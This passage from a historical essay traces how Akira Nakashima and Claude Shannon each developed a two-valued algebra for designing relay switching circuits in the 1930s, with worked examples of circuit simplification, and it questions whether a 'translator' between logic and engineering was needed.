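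Still, the need came late. If it began with Molina in 1906, the absence of a translator can explain at most 31 of the 83 years between Boole's 1854 book and Shannon's thesis, or at most seven if the need began only around 1930, when circuit design had become sophisticated and hard to pass on.

### Whether knowing both fields is enough

The remark attributed to Shannon, that nobody else knew both fields at the same time, is wrong if it covers the whole period since Boole. Few people can have been better prepared than Peirce, who worked as a physicist at the United States Coast and Geodetic Survey, where he measured gravity with pendulums. Burks credits him with the idea of truth tables and with showing that "not-and" or "not-or" alone is enough to define every operation in the algebra. Ehrenfest, also a physicist, knew enough logic to review a textbook on it and point out an application that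 its readers could easily miss. Both men's proposals still led nowhere, so knowing both fields was not enough.

The two proposals led nowhere for different reasons. In 1886 Peirce had no circuits complicated enough to need the algebra, and he described the idea to only one person, who had already changed profession. By 1910 automatic exchanges were beginning to create a need for it, but Ehrenfest's readers had no worked method, and the designers who might have used one were unlikely to see his review.

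A defender of the translator claim can answer that a suggestion is not yet a translation, because neither man made the algebra into a working tool. Peirce showed how to connect contacts for "and" and "or", but he gave no procedure for turning a list of requirements into an economical circuit. Shannon's remark that the connection was trivial supports this answer. On this reading, plenty of people may have known both fields, but few also did the work of turning the algebra into a design method.

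This defence is fair, but it weakens the claim as an explanation. If only those who finish the job count as translators, then "there was no translator" means little more than "nobody had finished the job", and it doesn't explain why capable people stopped early. Peirce stopped at least partly because he cared more about reasoning than about circuits. Ehrenfest's reasons are harder to know, but he was a physicist reviewing a book, with no telephone exchange to design and nothing to lose by leaving the idea to others. Shannon, by contrast, worked every day on a machine with a complicated relay circuit.

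## Nakashima's algebra, built from relay practice

Unlike Peirce and Ehrenfest, who knew the logic but had no telephone exchange to design, Akira Nakashima (1908–1970) was a circuit designer who didn't know that Boole's algebra existed. He took a degree in electrical engineering at Tokyo Imperial University in 1930 and went straight to Nippon Electric (NEC), where he designed relay circuits for automatic exchanges and remote control. By the end of 1936 he had worked out the algebra's basic laws for himself.

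The Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum describes relay design at the time as a matter of inspiration. Engineers who designed exchanges were known as "temperamental artists", and those who worked on transmission as "intellectual people". Holbrook and Brown described American relay design around 1930 in much the same way. Nakashima wanted to replace inspiration with a theory, so he collected earlier designers' circuits and looked for common patterns. According to *Mr. Akira Nakashima and Switching Theory*, a commendation by the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan, he divided the circuits into parts that each did one recognisable job, sorted the parts by job, and noticed that they followed regular rules.

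### Zero or infinity

Impedance is the opposition a component offers to current. A closed contact offers practically none, and an open contact blocks the current completely, so Nakashima gave every contact an impedance of either 0 or infinity. The value changes as the relay operates and releases. He wrote A + B for contacts A and B in series and AB for the two in parallel. Most engineers now write AB for series and A + B for parallel, as earlier examples here did, but Shannon (1938) made the same choice as Nakashima, with 1 in place of infinity.

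The plus sign comes naturally to an electrical engineer, because impedances in series add. The product needs more care, because zero times infinity has no fixed value in ordinary arithmetic. Here the product is 0, since a closed contact in parallel with an open one still conducts.

| A | B | A + B (series) | AB (parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

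The laws follow from this table. Two equal impedances in series normally give twice the impedance, and in parallel they give half. But doubling or halving makes no difference to 0 or to infinity, so

A + A = A and AA = A

In a circuit, two make contacts on the same relay do no more than one, whether they are in series or in parallel. This gives the equation A + A = A, the law that Jevons urged on Boole in 1863. Boole found the law unacceptable because of a subtraction that fails with impedances, since infinity minus infinity has no fixed value. An engineer who starts from contacts therefore gets the inclusive algebra at once, whereas Jevons's correction came ten years after Boole's book.

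The absorption law, A + AB = A, describes a contact A in series with a parallel pair, A and B. If A is open, its impedance is infinite and so is the total impedance. If A is closed, the pair conducts through its own A contact, and the total is 0 + 0 = 0. The total always equals A, so the designer can remove the pair. The companion law, A(A + B) = A, lets the designer remove a series branch, A and B, that is in parallel with A.

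Other laws look stranger beside school algebra. Multiplying out (A + B)(A + C) at school gives four terms. Here it gives

(A + B)(A + C) = A + BC

If A is closed, both sides equal BC. If A is open, both sides are infinite. This is, in Nakashima's notation, the law that reduced the lamp circuit from four contacts to three by letting two branches share a contact on A.

In *Акира Накашима и логическое моделирование дискретных схем*, a Russian study of Nakashima's papers, V. I. Levin reports that Nakashima proved this law and its companion, A(B + C) = AB + AC, by substituting the values, which gives only eight cases for three letters. Nakashima remarked that the same method would prove that order and grouping don't matter. He also drew the matching circuits so that a designer could use each law without doing any algebra.

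### Opposite circuits

Designers often need a circuit that is open exactly when another is closed. Nakashima dealt with this problem before he had an algebra. In a long article of September 1935, he called a group of contacts a "simple partial path" if they were all in series or all in parallel, and he considered two changes to such a path. The first replaces every make contact with a break contact on the same relay, and vice versa. The second keeps the contacts but changes the connection from series to parallel, or from parallel to series. One of his theorems is that a path with both changes is always open when the original is closed, and closed when the original is open.

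Written with an accent for the opposite contact, the theorem becomes

(A + B)′ = A′B′ and (AB)′ = A′ + B′

Logicians call these equations De Morgan's laws, after the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. The impedances are enough to prove the first. A + B is 0 only if A and B are both 0, and then A′ and B′ are both infinite, so A′B′ is infinite. Otherwise, at least one of A and B is infinite, so A + B is infinite. At least one of A′ and B′ is then 0, so A′B′ is 0. The two sides of the equation therefore agree in both cases. The proof of the second law is the same with series and parallel exchanged.

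The earlier ringing circuit has a make contact D on the dialling relay and a break contact E′ on the engaged relay, and is written D + E′. Its opposite, D′E, has a break contact on the dialling relay in parallel with a make contact on the engaged relay, and conducts whenever the telephone should stay silent.

Another theorem in the 1935 article extends the method to larger circuits. If two paths each have an opposite, joining the paths in series and their opposites in parallel produces two larger circuits that are also opposites. A designer can repeat this step as often as needed. For example, the opposite of A + BC is A′(B′ + C′).

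Levin counts sixteen theorems in the article and argues that they are logical in substance, although Nakashima wrote them in the language of circuit designers and gave no formal proofs. Levin supplies his own proofs in modern Boolean notation, with 0 and 1 instead of 0 and infinity, which makes the article look more like Boolean algebra than it did in 1935. Still, the theorem about opposite circuits amounts to De Morgan's laws in any notation. In the algebra he published a year later, Nakashima defined his sign for "not" as changing both the contacts and the connection, and relied on the theorem to establish that this reverses the value.

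### Six contacts reduced to three

IEEJ illustrates the theory with a circuit of six contacts that reduces to three. A circuit of the kind that cut and try produces can give the same saving. Suppose a designer first provides for two cases, A with B and A with C, using two parallel branches. The designer then remembers that nothing should happen unless B or C has operated, and adds a parallel pair, B and C, in series with the rest. The impedance is

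(A + B)(A + C) + BC

The law for shared contacts turns the first part into A + BC, which leaves

A + BC + BC = A + BC

The last step uses A + A = A with the pair BC in place of A. Nakashima had already allowed this kind of substitution in his 1935 article, with a theorem that any contact can be replaced by a whole circuit that behaves in the same way. Three contacts remain, and the pair added as a precaution was unnecessary.

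Some circuits don't divide into series and parallel parts. In a bridge, an upper wire carries contact A and then C, a lower wire carries B and then D, and a fifth contact, E, connects the midpoints of the two wires. Current can take four routes: through A and C, through B and D, through A, E and D, or through B, E and C. Each route is a series path, and the bridge conducts if any route does. Its impedance is therefore the product of four sums:

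(A + C)(B + D)(A + D + E)(B + C + E)

Built directly from this expression, the circuit would need ten contacts. Taking out the shared A and the shared B gives

(A + C(D + E))(B + D(C + E))

which needs eight. The bridge itself needs five. So the algebra can describe what a bridge does, but a designer who only simplifies expressions will never find one, because every expression stands for a series and parallel circuit. Nakashima treated bridges in the paper of 1936, by rewriting them as series and parallel circuits with repeated contacts. Levin regards this as an important achievement for its date.

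A December 1937 paper applied the rule about routes to networks of any shape. One of its examples, as Levin presents it, has seven terminals joined by ten paths. Thirteen routes lead from the first terminal to the last without visiting any terminal twice, and the product of the thirteen sums contains sixty letters. Absorption can't shorten it, since no such route contains another. Nakashima therefore cut large networks into sections with two input and two output terminals, worked out each section, and combined the results. Transmission engineers already analysed telephone lines this way.

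He also tried to make an algebra of timing. The 1935 article has a theorem that a series path of make contacts closes when its last contact closes and opens when its first contact opens. A second theorem swaps "first" and "last" for parallel paths. If A closes after 3 milliseconds and B after 5, the two in series close after 5 and the two in parallel after 3. Brief gaps, such as the one in the lamp circuit with its third branch removed, depend on these timing differences, which an algebra of settled states leaves out. Levin credits Nakashima with understanding the problem and inventing a notation for it, but thinks he lacked suitable mathematics. Levin has a stake in this judgement, because the mathematics he proposes is a "continuous logic" that he himself published in 1971 and 1972.

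### The papers, 1934 to 1941

Nakashima began with a series in NEC's own journal, "The Theory and Practice of Relay Circuit Engineering", which ran from November 1934 to September 1935. Yamada (2004), in *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan*, records that Nakashima also gave an invited talk that September at the Telegraph and Telephone Society in Tokyo, which included De Morgan's theorem. The society's journal published the long article at the same time.

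In 1936 NEC moved Nakashima from exchanges to transmission. From then on he could work on relay theory only at home at night. The chief engineer, Yasujiro Niwa, encouraged him, as did Masao Hanzawa, a colleague who had stayed in exchange engineering. Nakashima and Hanzawa wrote the paper that set out the algebra during this period.

| Main subject | In Japanese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems in words about contacts and paths | September 1935 | May 1936 |
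| The algebra, with Hanzawa | December 1936 and February 1937 | February 1938, much shortened |
| Networks of any shape | December 1937 and January 1938 | November 1938, much shortened |
| Expansion theorem and circuit design, with Hanzawa | May and August 1940 | April and October 1941 |

Levin lists thirteen Japanese publications, counting the company series as one, and nine English versions, one of them only an abstract. Yamada (2012), in *中嶋章のスイッチング理論*, considers the December 1936 paper the most important. Its English version came out six months after Shannon submitted his thesis. The 1935 theorems had been available in English since May 1936, but without equations of the kind derived above.

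The date of Nakashima's invention therefore depends on what counts as the invention. He had De Morgan's laws in words by September 1935, and he published an algebra for calculating with circuits in December 1936. The IPSJ Computer Museum's biography places his use of letters and signs near the start of his research, which may be right, but it is hard to date notation he had not yet published. Both the 1935 and 1936 dates are earlier than Shannon's thesis of August 1937.

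### When he learned that it was Boole's algebra

Nobody disputes that Nakashima started without Boole. The IPSJ Computer Museum's page *Switching Theory/Relay Circuit Network Theory/Theory of Logical Mathematics* describes him as unaware that Boolean algebra existed. The half-German title of his January 1936 article in the NEC journal, "On Reziprozitätsgesetze" ("laws of reciprocity"), is a small piece of evidence that fits this account. If the article dealt with opposite circuits, as the title suggests, he had given De Morgan's laws a name that sounds like circuit theory.

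On Levin's reading, Nakashima still didn't know in December 1936 that his algebra was Boole's. The paper with Hanzawa doesn't name the algebra, and it proves or notes elementary laws that any logic textbook would have supplied. The museum's biography says only that he recognised the algebra "several years later". IEEJ adds that he and his colleagues were looking into the mathematical background of their theory when they made the discovery. Some accounts give the year as 1938, which agrees with "several years" counting from the company series of 1934. That date is plausible, but the sources firmly establish only that he learned of Boole after the algebra was in print. The first paper in which Nakashima cited Boole or Schröder would give a latest possible date, but none of these accounts identifies it.

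Toma Kawanishi, writing in 2019, thought Nakashima was reluctant to leave electrical engineering for abstract algebra. Nakashima's choice of subjects supports this reading. Between April 1937 and February 1938 he published on four-terminal networks, the impedance between two points and transfer impedance, all topics in transmission engineering, and only one title from those months mentions algebraic expressions. He asked what his algebra could do for larger networks, whereas a mathematician with a new algebra would probably have asked which of its laws are basic, as Huntington did. This reluctance may also have delayed his discovery of Boole, since he had little reason to search the logic literature while he thought of his letters as impedances.

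### Relays that depend on their own past

Engineers passed the algebra on to its next users in Japan. Niwa urged Kan-ichi Ohashi, of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory, to read one of Nakashima's papers in the NEC journal. The paper fascinated Ohashi and, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, was his first contact with Boolean algebra. He noticed that the theory covered only combinational circuits, whose output depends on present inputs alone.

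A relay that holds itself shows the difficulty. Its coil receives current through a key, P, or through its own make contact, X, in series with a release contact, R. The impedance of the coil circuit is P(X + R). The make contact closes when the coil circuit is closed, which suggests the equation

X = P(X + R)

When nobody is touching either control, P is open and R is closed, and the equation reduces to X = X. This is true whether or not the relay has operated, so the algebra doesn't determine which state the relay is in.

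The equation leaves out the short delay, d, between a change in the coil circuit and the movement of the contact. With the delay included, it becomes

X(t + d) = P(t)(X(t) + R(t))

where t is the time. With both controls untouched, the relay's next state now equals its present state, so it remembers. Pressing the key makes P equal to 0, and X becomes 0 after the delay. Opening the release contact while the key is up makes X infinite again.

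Ohashi included time explicitly in his equations and invented a calculus for solving them, but they were difficult to solve. Mochinori Goto, a younger researcher at the laboratory, made this easier by adding the delay to the algebra itself. He called the result "logical mathematics" and used it to solve equations in which the unknown was a function of time. Yasuo Komamiya also worked on extending the algebra to sequential circuits, whose output depends on past as well as present inputs. Levin credits this group with using the theory to help design Japan's first relay computers, the ETL Mark 1 and Mark 2.

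### What the logic books would have saved him

Every law that Nakashima needed for simplifying circuits was in print before he was born. He could have learned them all from Couturat's 1905 textbook in an afternoon or two. The laws were also the easier part of the work, because checking a law with three letters takes only eight lines once a contact has just two values. It was harder to see a contact as a quantity with two values, and series and parallel connections as operations on such quantities. Logic books didn't discuss contacts, bridge circuits or the order in which relays move.

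They would have helped more with synthesis, finding a circuit for a given behaviour. Boole's expansion theorem of 1854 gives a first circuit directly from a table of the required behaviour. According to Levin, Shannon had this expansion in 1938 and Nakashima's earlier papers lacked it. Nakashima and Hanzawa published on it in 1940, more than three years after their algebra. By then they could have taken it from the logicians or from Shannon, or rediscovered it themselves. A colleague who knew Boole's work could have shown them the expansion in 1936.

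A translator would thus have saved Nakashima a few years on one important method, but he didn't need one to get the algebra. He had a pressing engineering problem and rebuilt the mathematics from the circuits in front of him, slightly earlier than the same result was reached at MIT. This is a serious problem for the claim that relay design waited for somebody who knew both fields.

Defenders of the claim can reply that a translator might have produced the same result in 1920, which Nakashima's success doesn't rule out. They can also point out that two-valued algebra is unusually easy to rebuild because a newcomer can prove each law by trying every case, which few branches of mathematics allow. An engineer who needed a harder theory might have been stuck without help. Both replies are reasonable, but they replace the claim that a discovery depends on a translator with the claim that a translator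 speeds it up, by an amount that depends on how hard the mathematics is to reinvent.

Nakashima's research depended on having time to work on relays. He spent four years on them in NEC's research department before he published anything, and after his transfer in 1936 he continued in the evenings. When Japan entered the Second World War, NEC moved him again, to radar and wireless. The new job took up his evenings and holidays as well, and his research on relay circuits ended.

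## Shannon's thesis: from relay diagrams to equations and back

Claude Shannon arrived at nearly the same algebra as Nakashima from the opposite direction. He had learned some logic before he became interested in a relay circuit, so he recognised the algebra when he began to write equations for the circuit.

Shannon grew up in the small town of Gaylord, Michigan. According to *Shannon, Claude Elwood*, an encyclopedia entry, he earned pocket money by fixing radios and ran a telegraph along barbed wire to a friend's house. He entered the University of Michigan in 1932 and took degrees in both engineering and mathematics, mostly because he couldn't decide between them. Havey quotes him as saying it was easy to do both because the courses overlapped so much.

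Philosophy 33, the elective in which Havey says he met Boole's work, covered inductive and deductive logic. On a surviving final exam, students had to put this argument into symbols and test it: anything infinite, omniscient and perfect has no potency; God has no potency; therefore God is infinite, omniscient and perfect. The argument is invalid for the same reason as the earlier one, which concluded that Bob must be an archivist because he has a degree.

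There is some doubt about which department taught Shannon logic. A biographical sketch quoted by the bookseller IberLibro says he studied it in mathematics courses, and he told Liversidge only that it was "a course at Michigan". His connection of logic with circuits looks less lucky if the mathematicians taught it, because anyone taking degrees in both mathematics and engineering could have met the subject, whereas few engineering students would have chosen a philosophy elective.

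At MIT, Shannon looked after the differential analyser, whose control circuit had more than a hundred relays. He graduated in 1936 and signed his thesis in August 1937, so the idea took him about a year, not the three years of work on the machine that Havey credits. The algebraist Frank L. Hitchcock supervised the thesis. Shannon presented a shorter version to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in June 1938, while he was still a student.

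### Circuits with two values

Shannon gave every circuit between two terminals a value called its hindrance, which is 0 when the circuit is closed and 1 when it is open. As in Nakashima's impedance algebra, addition represents circuits in series and multiplication represents circuits in parallel. A relay's letter stands for the hindrance of its make contacts, so it becomes 0 when the relay operates and those contacts close.

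His postulates give the same values as Nakashima's algebra, with 1 for infinity:

0 · 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 1

0 · 1 = 0 and 1 + 0 = 1

1 · 1 = 1 and 0 + 0 = 0

The last postulate states that a hindrance is always either 0 or 1. Of the equations in the postulates, only 1 + 1 = 1 differs from ordinary arithmetic. Swapping 0 with 1 and sums with products turns one equation on each line into the other. The same swap turns any theorem that follows from the postulates into another theorem, so one proof establishes both.

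Like Nakashima, Shannon proved laws by checking every case. For example, 1 · X = X holds because 1 · 0 = 0 and 1 · 1 = 1. The swap then yields 0 + X = X. In a circuit, these laws mean that adding an open branch in parallel or a closed contact in series makes no difference.

Shannon wrote X′ for the negative of X, which is 1 when X is 0 and 0 when X is 1. If X is the hindrance of a make contact on a relay, X′ is the hindrance of a break contact on the same relay. One of the two contacts is always open, so X + X′ = 1, and the other is always closed, so XX′ = 0.

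He showed how much the rules can save with this circuit of thirteen contacts:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

Contact W is in series with everything else. If W is open, the whole circuit is open, so the rest matters only when W is closed. The designer can therefore write 0 for W and 1 for W′ everywhere after the first letter. The bracket S + W′ + Z becomes 1, an open branch in parallel with the others, and drops out:

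W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

Now X and Y are also in series with the rest, and putting 0 for each of them in the brackets leaves

W + X + Y + Z(Z′ + S′V) = W + X + Y + ZS′V

The last step uses ZZ′ = 0. Six contacts remain, and relay W, which had three contacts in the original, now needs one.

### The match with logic

Shannon then compared these equations with the calculus of propositions, the part of logic that deals with whole statements.

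| Symbol | In a circuit | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| X | the circuit X | the statement X |
| 0 | closed | false |
| 1 | open | true |
| X + Y | X and Y in series | X or Y |
| XY | X and Y in parallel | X and Y |
| X′ | open when X is closed, closed when X is open | not X |

The table is easier to follow if X stands for the statement "circuit X is open", a reading Shannon suggested in a footnote. A series connection then means "or", as it did with the dark lamp earlier.

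To show that the match is exact, Shannon used six postulates for symbolic logic that Huntington had published in 1933, including a + b = b + a, a + a = a and ab + ab′ = a. The values 0 and 1, combined by Shannon's rules, satisfy all six, so he could take the rest of his laws for series and parallel circuits directly from logic, starting with De Morgan's.

He didn't need logic to prove these laws, but he could copy a list of useful laws out of a book instead of finding them one at a time. The list also included Boole's expansion theorem, which Nakashima's early papers lacked:

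f(X, Y, Z) = X f(1, Y, Z) + X′ f(0, Y, Z)

Here f is any circuit built from contacts on relays X, Y and Z, and f(0, Y, Z) is what remains of it once relay X has operated. The right-hand side describes two parallel pairs in series. When relay X operates, its make contact closes and bypasses f(1, Y, Z). Its break contact opens, so any current has to pass through f(0, Y, Z), as the designer wants. When relay X releases, the break contact bypasses f(0, Y, Z), and any current has to pass through f(1, Y, Z).

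Any function therefore has a circuit with only one make and one break contact on a relay of the designer's choice. A second relay needs at most two of each kind. Expanding about every letter turns a table of requirements into an expression with one product for each state in which the circuit should be open. The resulting circuit is correct but usually wasteful.

In the thesis, Shannon added that the match also works in the other direction, because circuits can represent logical relations. He wrote that people had obtained some interesting results this way, but that they were "of no importance here". Peirce had proposed this use of circuits to Marquand, though Shannon named nobody.

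### Bridges and opposites

Since algebraic expressions describe only series and parallel circuits, Shannon handled bridges with the theory that electrical engineers already used for networks of impedances.

Take the earlier bridge, with contacts A and then C on the upper wire, B and then D on the lower wire, and E between their midpoints. Three contacts, A, C and E, meet at the upper midpoint in a star. Engineers knew how to replace a star of impedances with a triangle that behaves identically at its three corners, a step they called the wye-to-delta transformation. With impedances the formulas contain fractions. With hindrances, each side of the triangle is just the sum of the two arms it replaces, here A + C, A + E and C + E. The bridge becomes a series and parallel circuit:

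(A + C)(B(A + E) + D(C + E)) = AB + CD + ADE + BCE

Shannon extended the transformation to stars with any number of arms, so a designer can remove the midpoints of a network one after another until only series and parallel connections remain.

The right-hand side can also be read directly from the drawing. Each product is a set of contacts that cuts the input off from the output when all of them are open. A and B form such a cut, as do A, D and E. Shannon described both this method and Nakashima's, which lists routes instead. He found cuts usually quicker because they give a sum of products, a form people are used to handling from school algebra.

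Another borrowed idea, duality, gives the opposite of a bridge. De Morgan's laws work only on series and parallel circuits, and the smallest one Shannon gave for this bridge has eight contacts. His method of duals needs only the drawing of the bridge. One point goes inside each of the bridge's two triangles, one in the space above the bridge, and one in the space below it. A line drawn across each contact joins the points on either side and carries the opposite contact. These lines form another bridge between the upper and lower points, with five contacts, A′ to E′.

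If current can cross the original bridge from left to right, it follows a path of closed contacts. The new bridge has an open contact wherever it crosses this path, so no current can get from top to bottom. Conversely, if the original is open, a cut runs through it from top to bottom, and the matching contacts in the new bridge are all closed. The proof works for any network that can be drawn flat without crossing wires, and the opposite network never needs more contacts than the original. Nakashima's 1935 theorem about opposite paths covered only series and parallel connections.

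### The selective circuit

Shannon combined these methods in an example he called a selective circuit. In it, a relay U should operate when exactly one, three or four of the relays w, x, y and z have operated, but not when none or two have.

The circuit that feeds U must be open in seven of the sixteen states, one with no relay operated and six with two. The expansion has one product for each:

wxyz + w′x′yz + w′xy′z + w′xyz′ + wx′y′z + wx′yz′ + wxy′z′

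In the first product every letter is 1, so no relay has operated. In the second, w and x have operated. Built as written, the circuit would need 28 contacts. Taking out shared letters gave Shannon a version with 20:

w(x(yz + y′z′) + x′(y′z + yz′)) + w′(x(y′z + yz′) + x′yz)

He called this the simplest series-parallel form, but it isn't. Grouping the relays in pairs gives a circuit with 17 contacts that is open in the same seven states:

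(wx′ + w′x)(yz′ + y′z) + (wx + w′x′y)(yz + y′z′)

The first half covers the four states in which one relay of each pair has operated. The second covers the other three.

Shannon's better circuits use the fact that only the number of operated relays matters. He called such functions symmetric and designed a general network for them, which resembles a set of railway tracks numbered from 0. Current starts on track 0 and passes the relays in order. At each relay, a break contact leads along the same track and a make contact leads up to the next one. After the last relay, the current is on the track whose number equals the number of operated relays. The designer connects relay U to the tracks for the counts that should operate it, here 1, 3 and 4.

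The full network for four relays has two contacts on w, four on x, six on y and eight on z, for a total of 20. Three of the z contacts lead to tracks 0 and 2, which are not connected to anything, so the designer can omit those three contacts. Two more z contacts lead from track 3 to tracks 3 and 4. Both tracks connect to U, so a plain wire can replace the two contacts, which leaves 15.

Shannon saved one more contact by designing the opposite circuit first. It should conduct when none or two of the relays have operated, so it uses tracks 0 and 2. Five contacts on z are again unnecessary. Track 3 no longer leads to an output, so the contact on y that leads up to it can also be removed, leaving 14. The network can be drawn flat without crossing wires, so its dual performs the original function with 14 contacts.

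Shannon thought this was "probably the most economical circuit of any sort" but gave no proof. It uses six fewer contacts than his own series-parallel circuit and three fewer than the 17-contact version.

### One lamp, several switches

Shannon tried to determine how much worse series-parallel circuits can be than other networks by finding the functions that need the most contacts. His candidates were the circuit that is open when an odd number of its variables are 1, and its opposite. He claimed that with n relays, each needs 3·2^(n−1) − 2 contacts in series-parallel form, because every added relay doubles the number of contacts and adds two. Two relays therefore need 4 contacts, three need 10 and four need 22.

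The track network does the same job with far fewer contacts. It needs only two tracks, one for even counts and one for odd. Each relay either leaves the current on its track or moves it to the other. This takes four contacts per relay, except for the first and last relays, which need two each. The total is 4(n − 1) contacts, or 12 for four relays.

Shannon pointed out that this network is the "familiar circuit" for controlling one light from several places, such as the top and bottom of a staircase, where flipping any switch changes the light. Electricians were thus already using an economical circuit that no series-parallel expression describes directly. Shannon's theory explained why it works and extended it to other symmetric functions.

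His figure for the series-parallel version is too high, however. In this circuit for four relays, the hindrance is 1 when an odd number of letters are 1:

(wx′ + w′x)(yz + y′z′) + (wx + w′x′)(yz′ + y′z)

Splitting the relays into halves gives a circuit with 16 contacts, compared with the 22 Shannon got by expanding about one relay at a time. He had argued that no other expansion could do better because the function is symmetric. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) contains a proof that repeated halving needs at most n² letters when n, the number of relays, is a power of two. *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015) cites a result by Khrapchenko that no series-parallel expression can use fewer than n², so 16 is the minimum for four relays.

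| Relays | Shannon's series-parallel count | True series-parallel minimum | Shannon's track network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 382 | 64 | 28 |
| 16 | 98,302 | 256 | 60 |

The track network still wins by a growing margin, though a much smaller one than Shannon believed.

He was also wrong to think that no function needs more contacts than these two. By his own count there are 2^(2^n) functions of n variables, or 2^65,536 for sixteen relays. Fewer than 2^2,048 series-parallel circuits have 256 contacts or fewer, since each contact is one of only 32 kinds and the number of ways to connect them is limited. Almost every function of sixteen relays therefore needs more than 256 contacts. These mistakes don't affect the circuits Shannon designed, but they show that he had not solved how to minimize the number of contacts.

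### Adding and remembering

Shannon also designed a circuit that adds binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1. People add them column by column from the right, as they do decimal numbers, and carry a 1 when a column adds up to two or more. In binary, 6 + 3 is 110 + 011.

| Column, from the right | Digit of 6 | Digit of 3 | Carried in | Digit of the sum | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
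| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the sum is 1001, or 9. In each column, the sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three of the incoming digits are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two are. Both rules depend only on how many digits are 1, so they are symmetric functions, and the track network gives a circuit for each. The sum digit uses the staircase circuit with three switches. Shannon represented a 1 by an open contact and used one relay for each digit of the sum and one for each carry.

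The adder illustrated Shannon's much broader claim that relays can carry out any operation that can be completely described in a finite number of steps using words such as "if", "or" and "and".

Steps that follow one another need circuits that remember, and his example is an electric lock with five buttons, a to e. The user must press c, then b, then a and c together, then d. Any wrong button sets off an alarm, U. Four relays, w, x, y and z, record how far the user has got, and z opens the lock. The equation for the first relay is

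w = cw + z′ + U′

The product cw lets the relay hold itself after the user presses c. The two break contacts in series release it once the lock opens or the alarm sounds. The second relay has the equation x = bx + w + z′ + U′. Because w is in series, pressing b has no effect on this relay until the user has pressed c. The third step needs another relay with a time delay, because nobody presses two buttons at exactly the same moment and the alarm would otherwise go off.

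The equations share many terms, and Shannon showed that one set of contacts can often serve several relays. If three relays each need contact A in series, they can all draw their current through a single A contact.

His notation also covered delays. If a relay takes p seconds to respond to a circuit X(t), its contacts have the hindrance X(t − p). The equation Z(t) = Z′(t − p) describes a relay whose own break contact feeds its coil. The relay operates, cuts off its current, releases, and starts again, giving a pulse every 2p seconds. By 1937, Shannon had thus written equations for sequential circuits, which Ohashi found missing from Nakashima's theory. But he gave no general way to solve them, and the designer had to decide how many extra relays a sequence needed.

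Shannon used the pulsing relay in the thesis's most ambitious example, a machine to print the smallest factor of every number up to 100 million. It would have about a thousand counters, one for each prime below 10,000. It would skip multiples of 2, 3 and 5, handle five numbers a second, and finish in about two months. J. P. Kulik had spent twenty years compiling a table of these factors by hand, but it contained too many errors to be worth publishing. Shannon left the machine out of the 1938 paper, along with a circuit that counts twelve people's votes and a treatment of networks by matrices, which he considered too cumbersome for practical work.

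### What Shannon borrowed and what he left to the designer

The 1938 paper has four references, all to works on logic. They are a bibliography printed in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in December 1936, the books by Couturat and Whitehead, and Huntington's postulates. The thesis also cites Boole, but for his textbook on finite differences, which Shannon used to solve the equation for his count of contacts. Shannon cited none of Boole's books on logic and relied on later authors for the algebra.

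Shannon took the star and triangle transformations, the idea of duality and much of his vocabulary from network theory. It also influenced his choice of symbols. He noted that swapping the plus sign and the product would have given the same theorems, but he preferred hindrance partly because it resembles impedance, which engineers used more often than its inverse. He cited no source for the track network or the contact counts, and both appear to be his own work.

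This division supports Shannon's remark to Liversidge that the link with logic was the easy part. The table matching circuits to statements takes up one page of a 69-page thesis. Someone who knew logic and relays could have written the table without being able to design the 14-contact circuit, which also depends on duality and on a new kind of network. Shannon's engineering degree included network theory, so a defender of the translator claim could fairly reply that he still needed only two fields. But other electrical engineers had the same training, and it doesn't account for the parts he invented.

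Shannon described his procedure for synthesis in four steps. The designer adds relays for any stages or delays, writes an equation for each relay, simplifies the equations and draws the circuit. To help with the equations, he supplied a table that turns words into symbols. Suppose U should operate if x has operated, and y or z has operated, and v or w or z has not. Then

U = x + yz + v′w′z′

The plus sign here means "and", because the requirement describes when circuits are closed instead of when they are open.

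Simplifying the equations is harder. Shannon gave no rule for choosing which law to apply next or for knowing when to stop, though he claimed that his laws always suffice to find the simplest series-parallel circuit and that using them takes only a little practice. He missed the 17-contact version of his own example, and later in the paper he conceded that the amount of simplification "depends somewhat on the ingenuity of the designer".

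The track network avoids this difficulty only for symmetric functions. Of the 65,536 functions of four letters, just 32 are symmetric. Some others become symmetric if make and break contacts are exchanged on some of the relays, but the designer has to notice that this is possible.

The equations also assume that a relay moves instantly, with its make contacts closing at the moment its break contacts open. One of Shannon's laws allows the third branch to be removed from the earlier lamp circuit, but this also removes the protection against a brief break in the current. He advised designers to ignore such timing while they simplified, then inspect the finished drawing for places that needed special contacts, such as ones that make before they break.

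## The other inventors of the 1930s, and what the cluster shows

Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, notes that Shannon's paper was not an isolated result. Besides Nakashima and Shannon, at least three people worked on a two-valued algebra of switches before 1940: Victor Shestakov in Moscow, Konrad Zuse in Berlin and Johanna Piesch in Vienna. If all five developed it independently, the absence of any one of them could hardly have delayed the idea for long. That conclusion depends on how well the evidence supports the dates and the claims of independence.

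### Shestakov's circuits and signals

Shestakov (1907–1987) was the son of a fitter in the Moscow railway workshops and had lost both parents by the age of twelve. At school he experimented with electricity and radio. In 1926 he applied to study electrical engineering and passed a mathematics exam that 425 candidates failed, but he failed political economy. According to Biryukov, Verstin and Levin, whose account draws on the family archive, he went through factory work, unemployment and a chemistry course he hated before studying physics at Moscow University.

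His postgraduate topic there was in the theory of oscillations, but he cared only about applying Boolean algebra to relays. The physicists weren't interested, so he turned to the university's logicians, and the mathematician Valery Glivenko became his supervisor.

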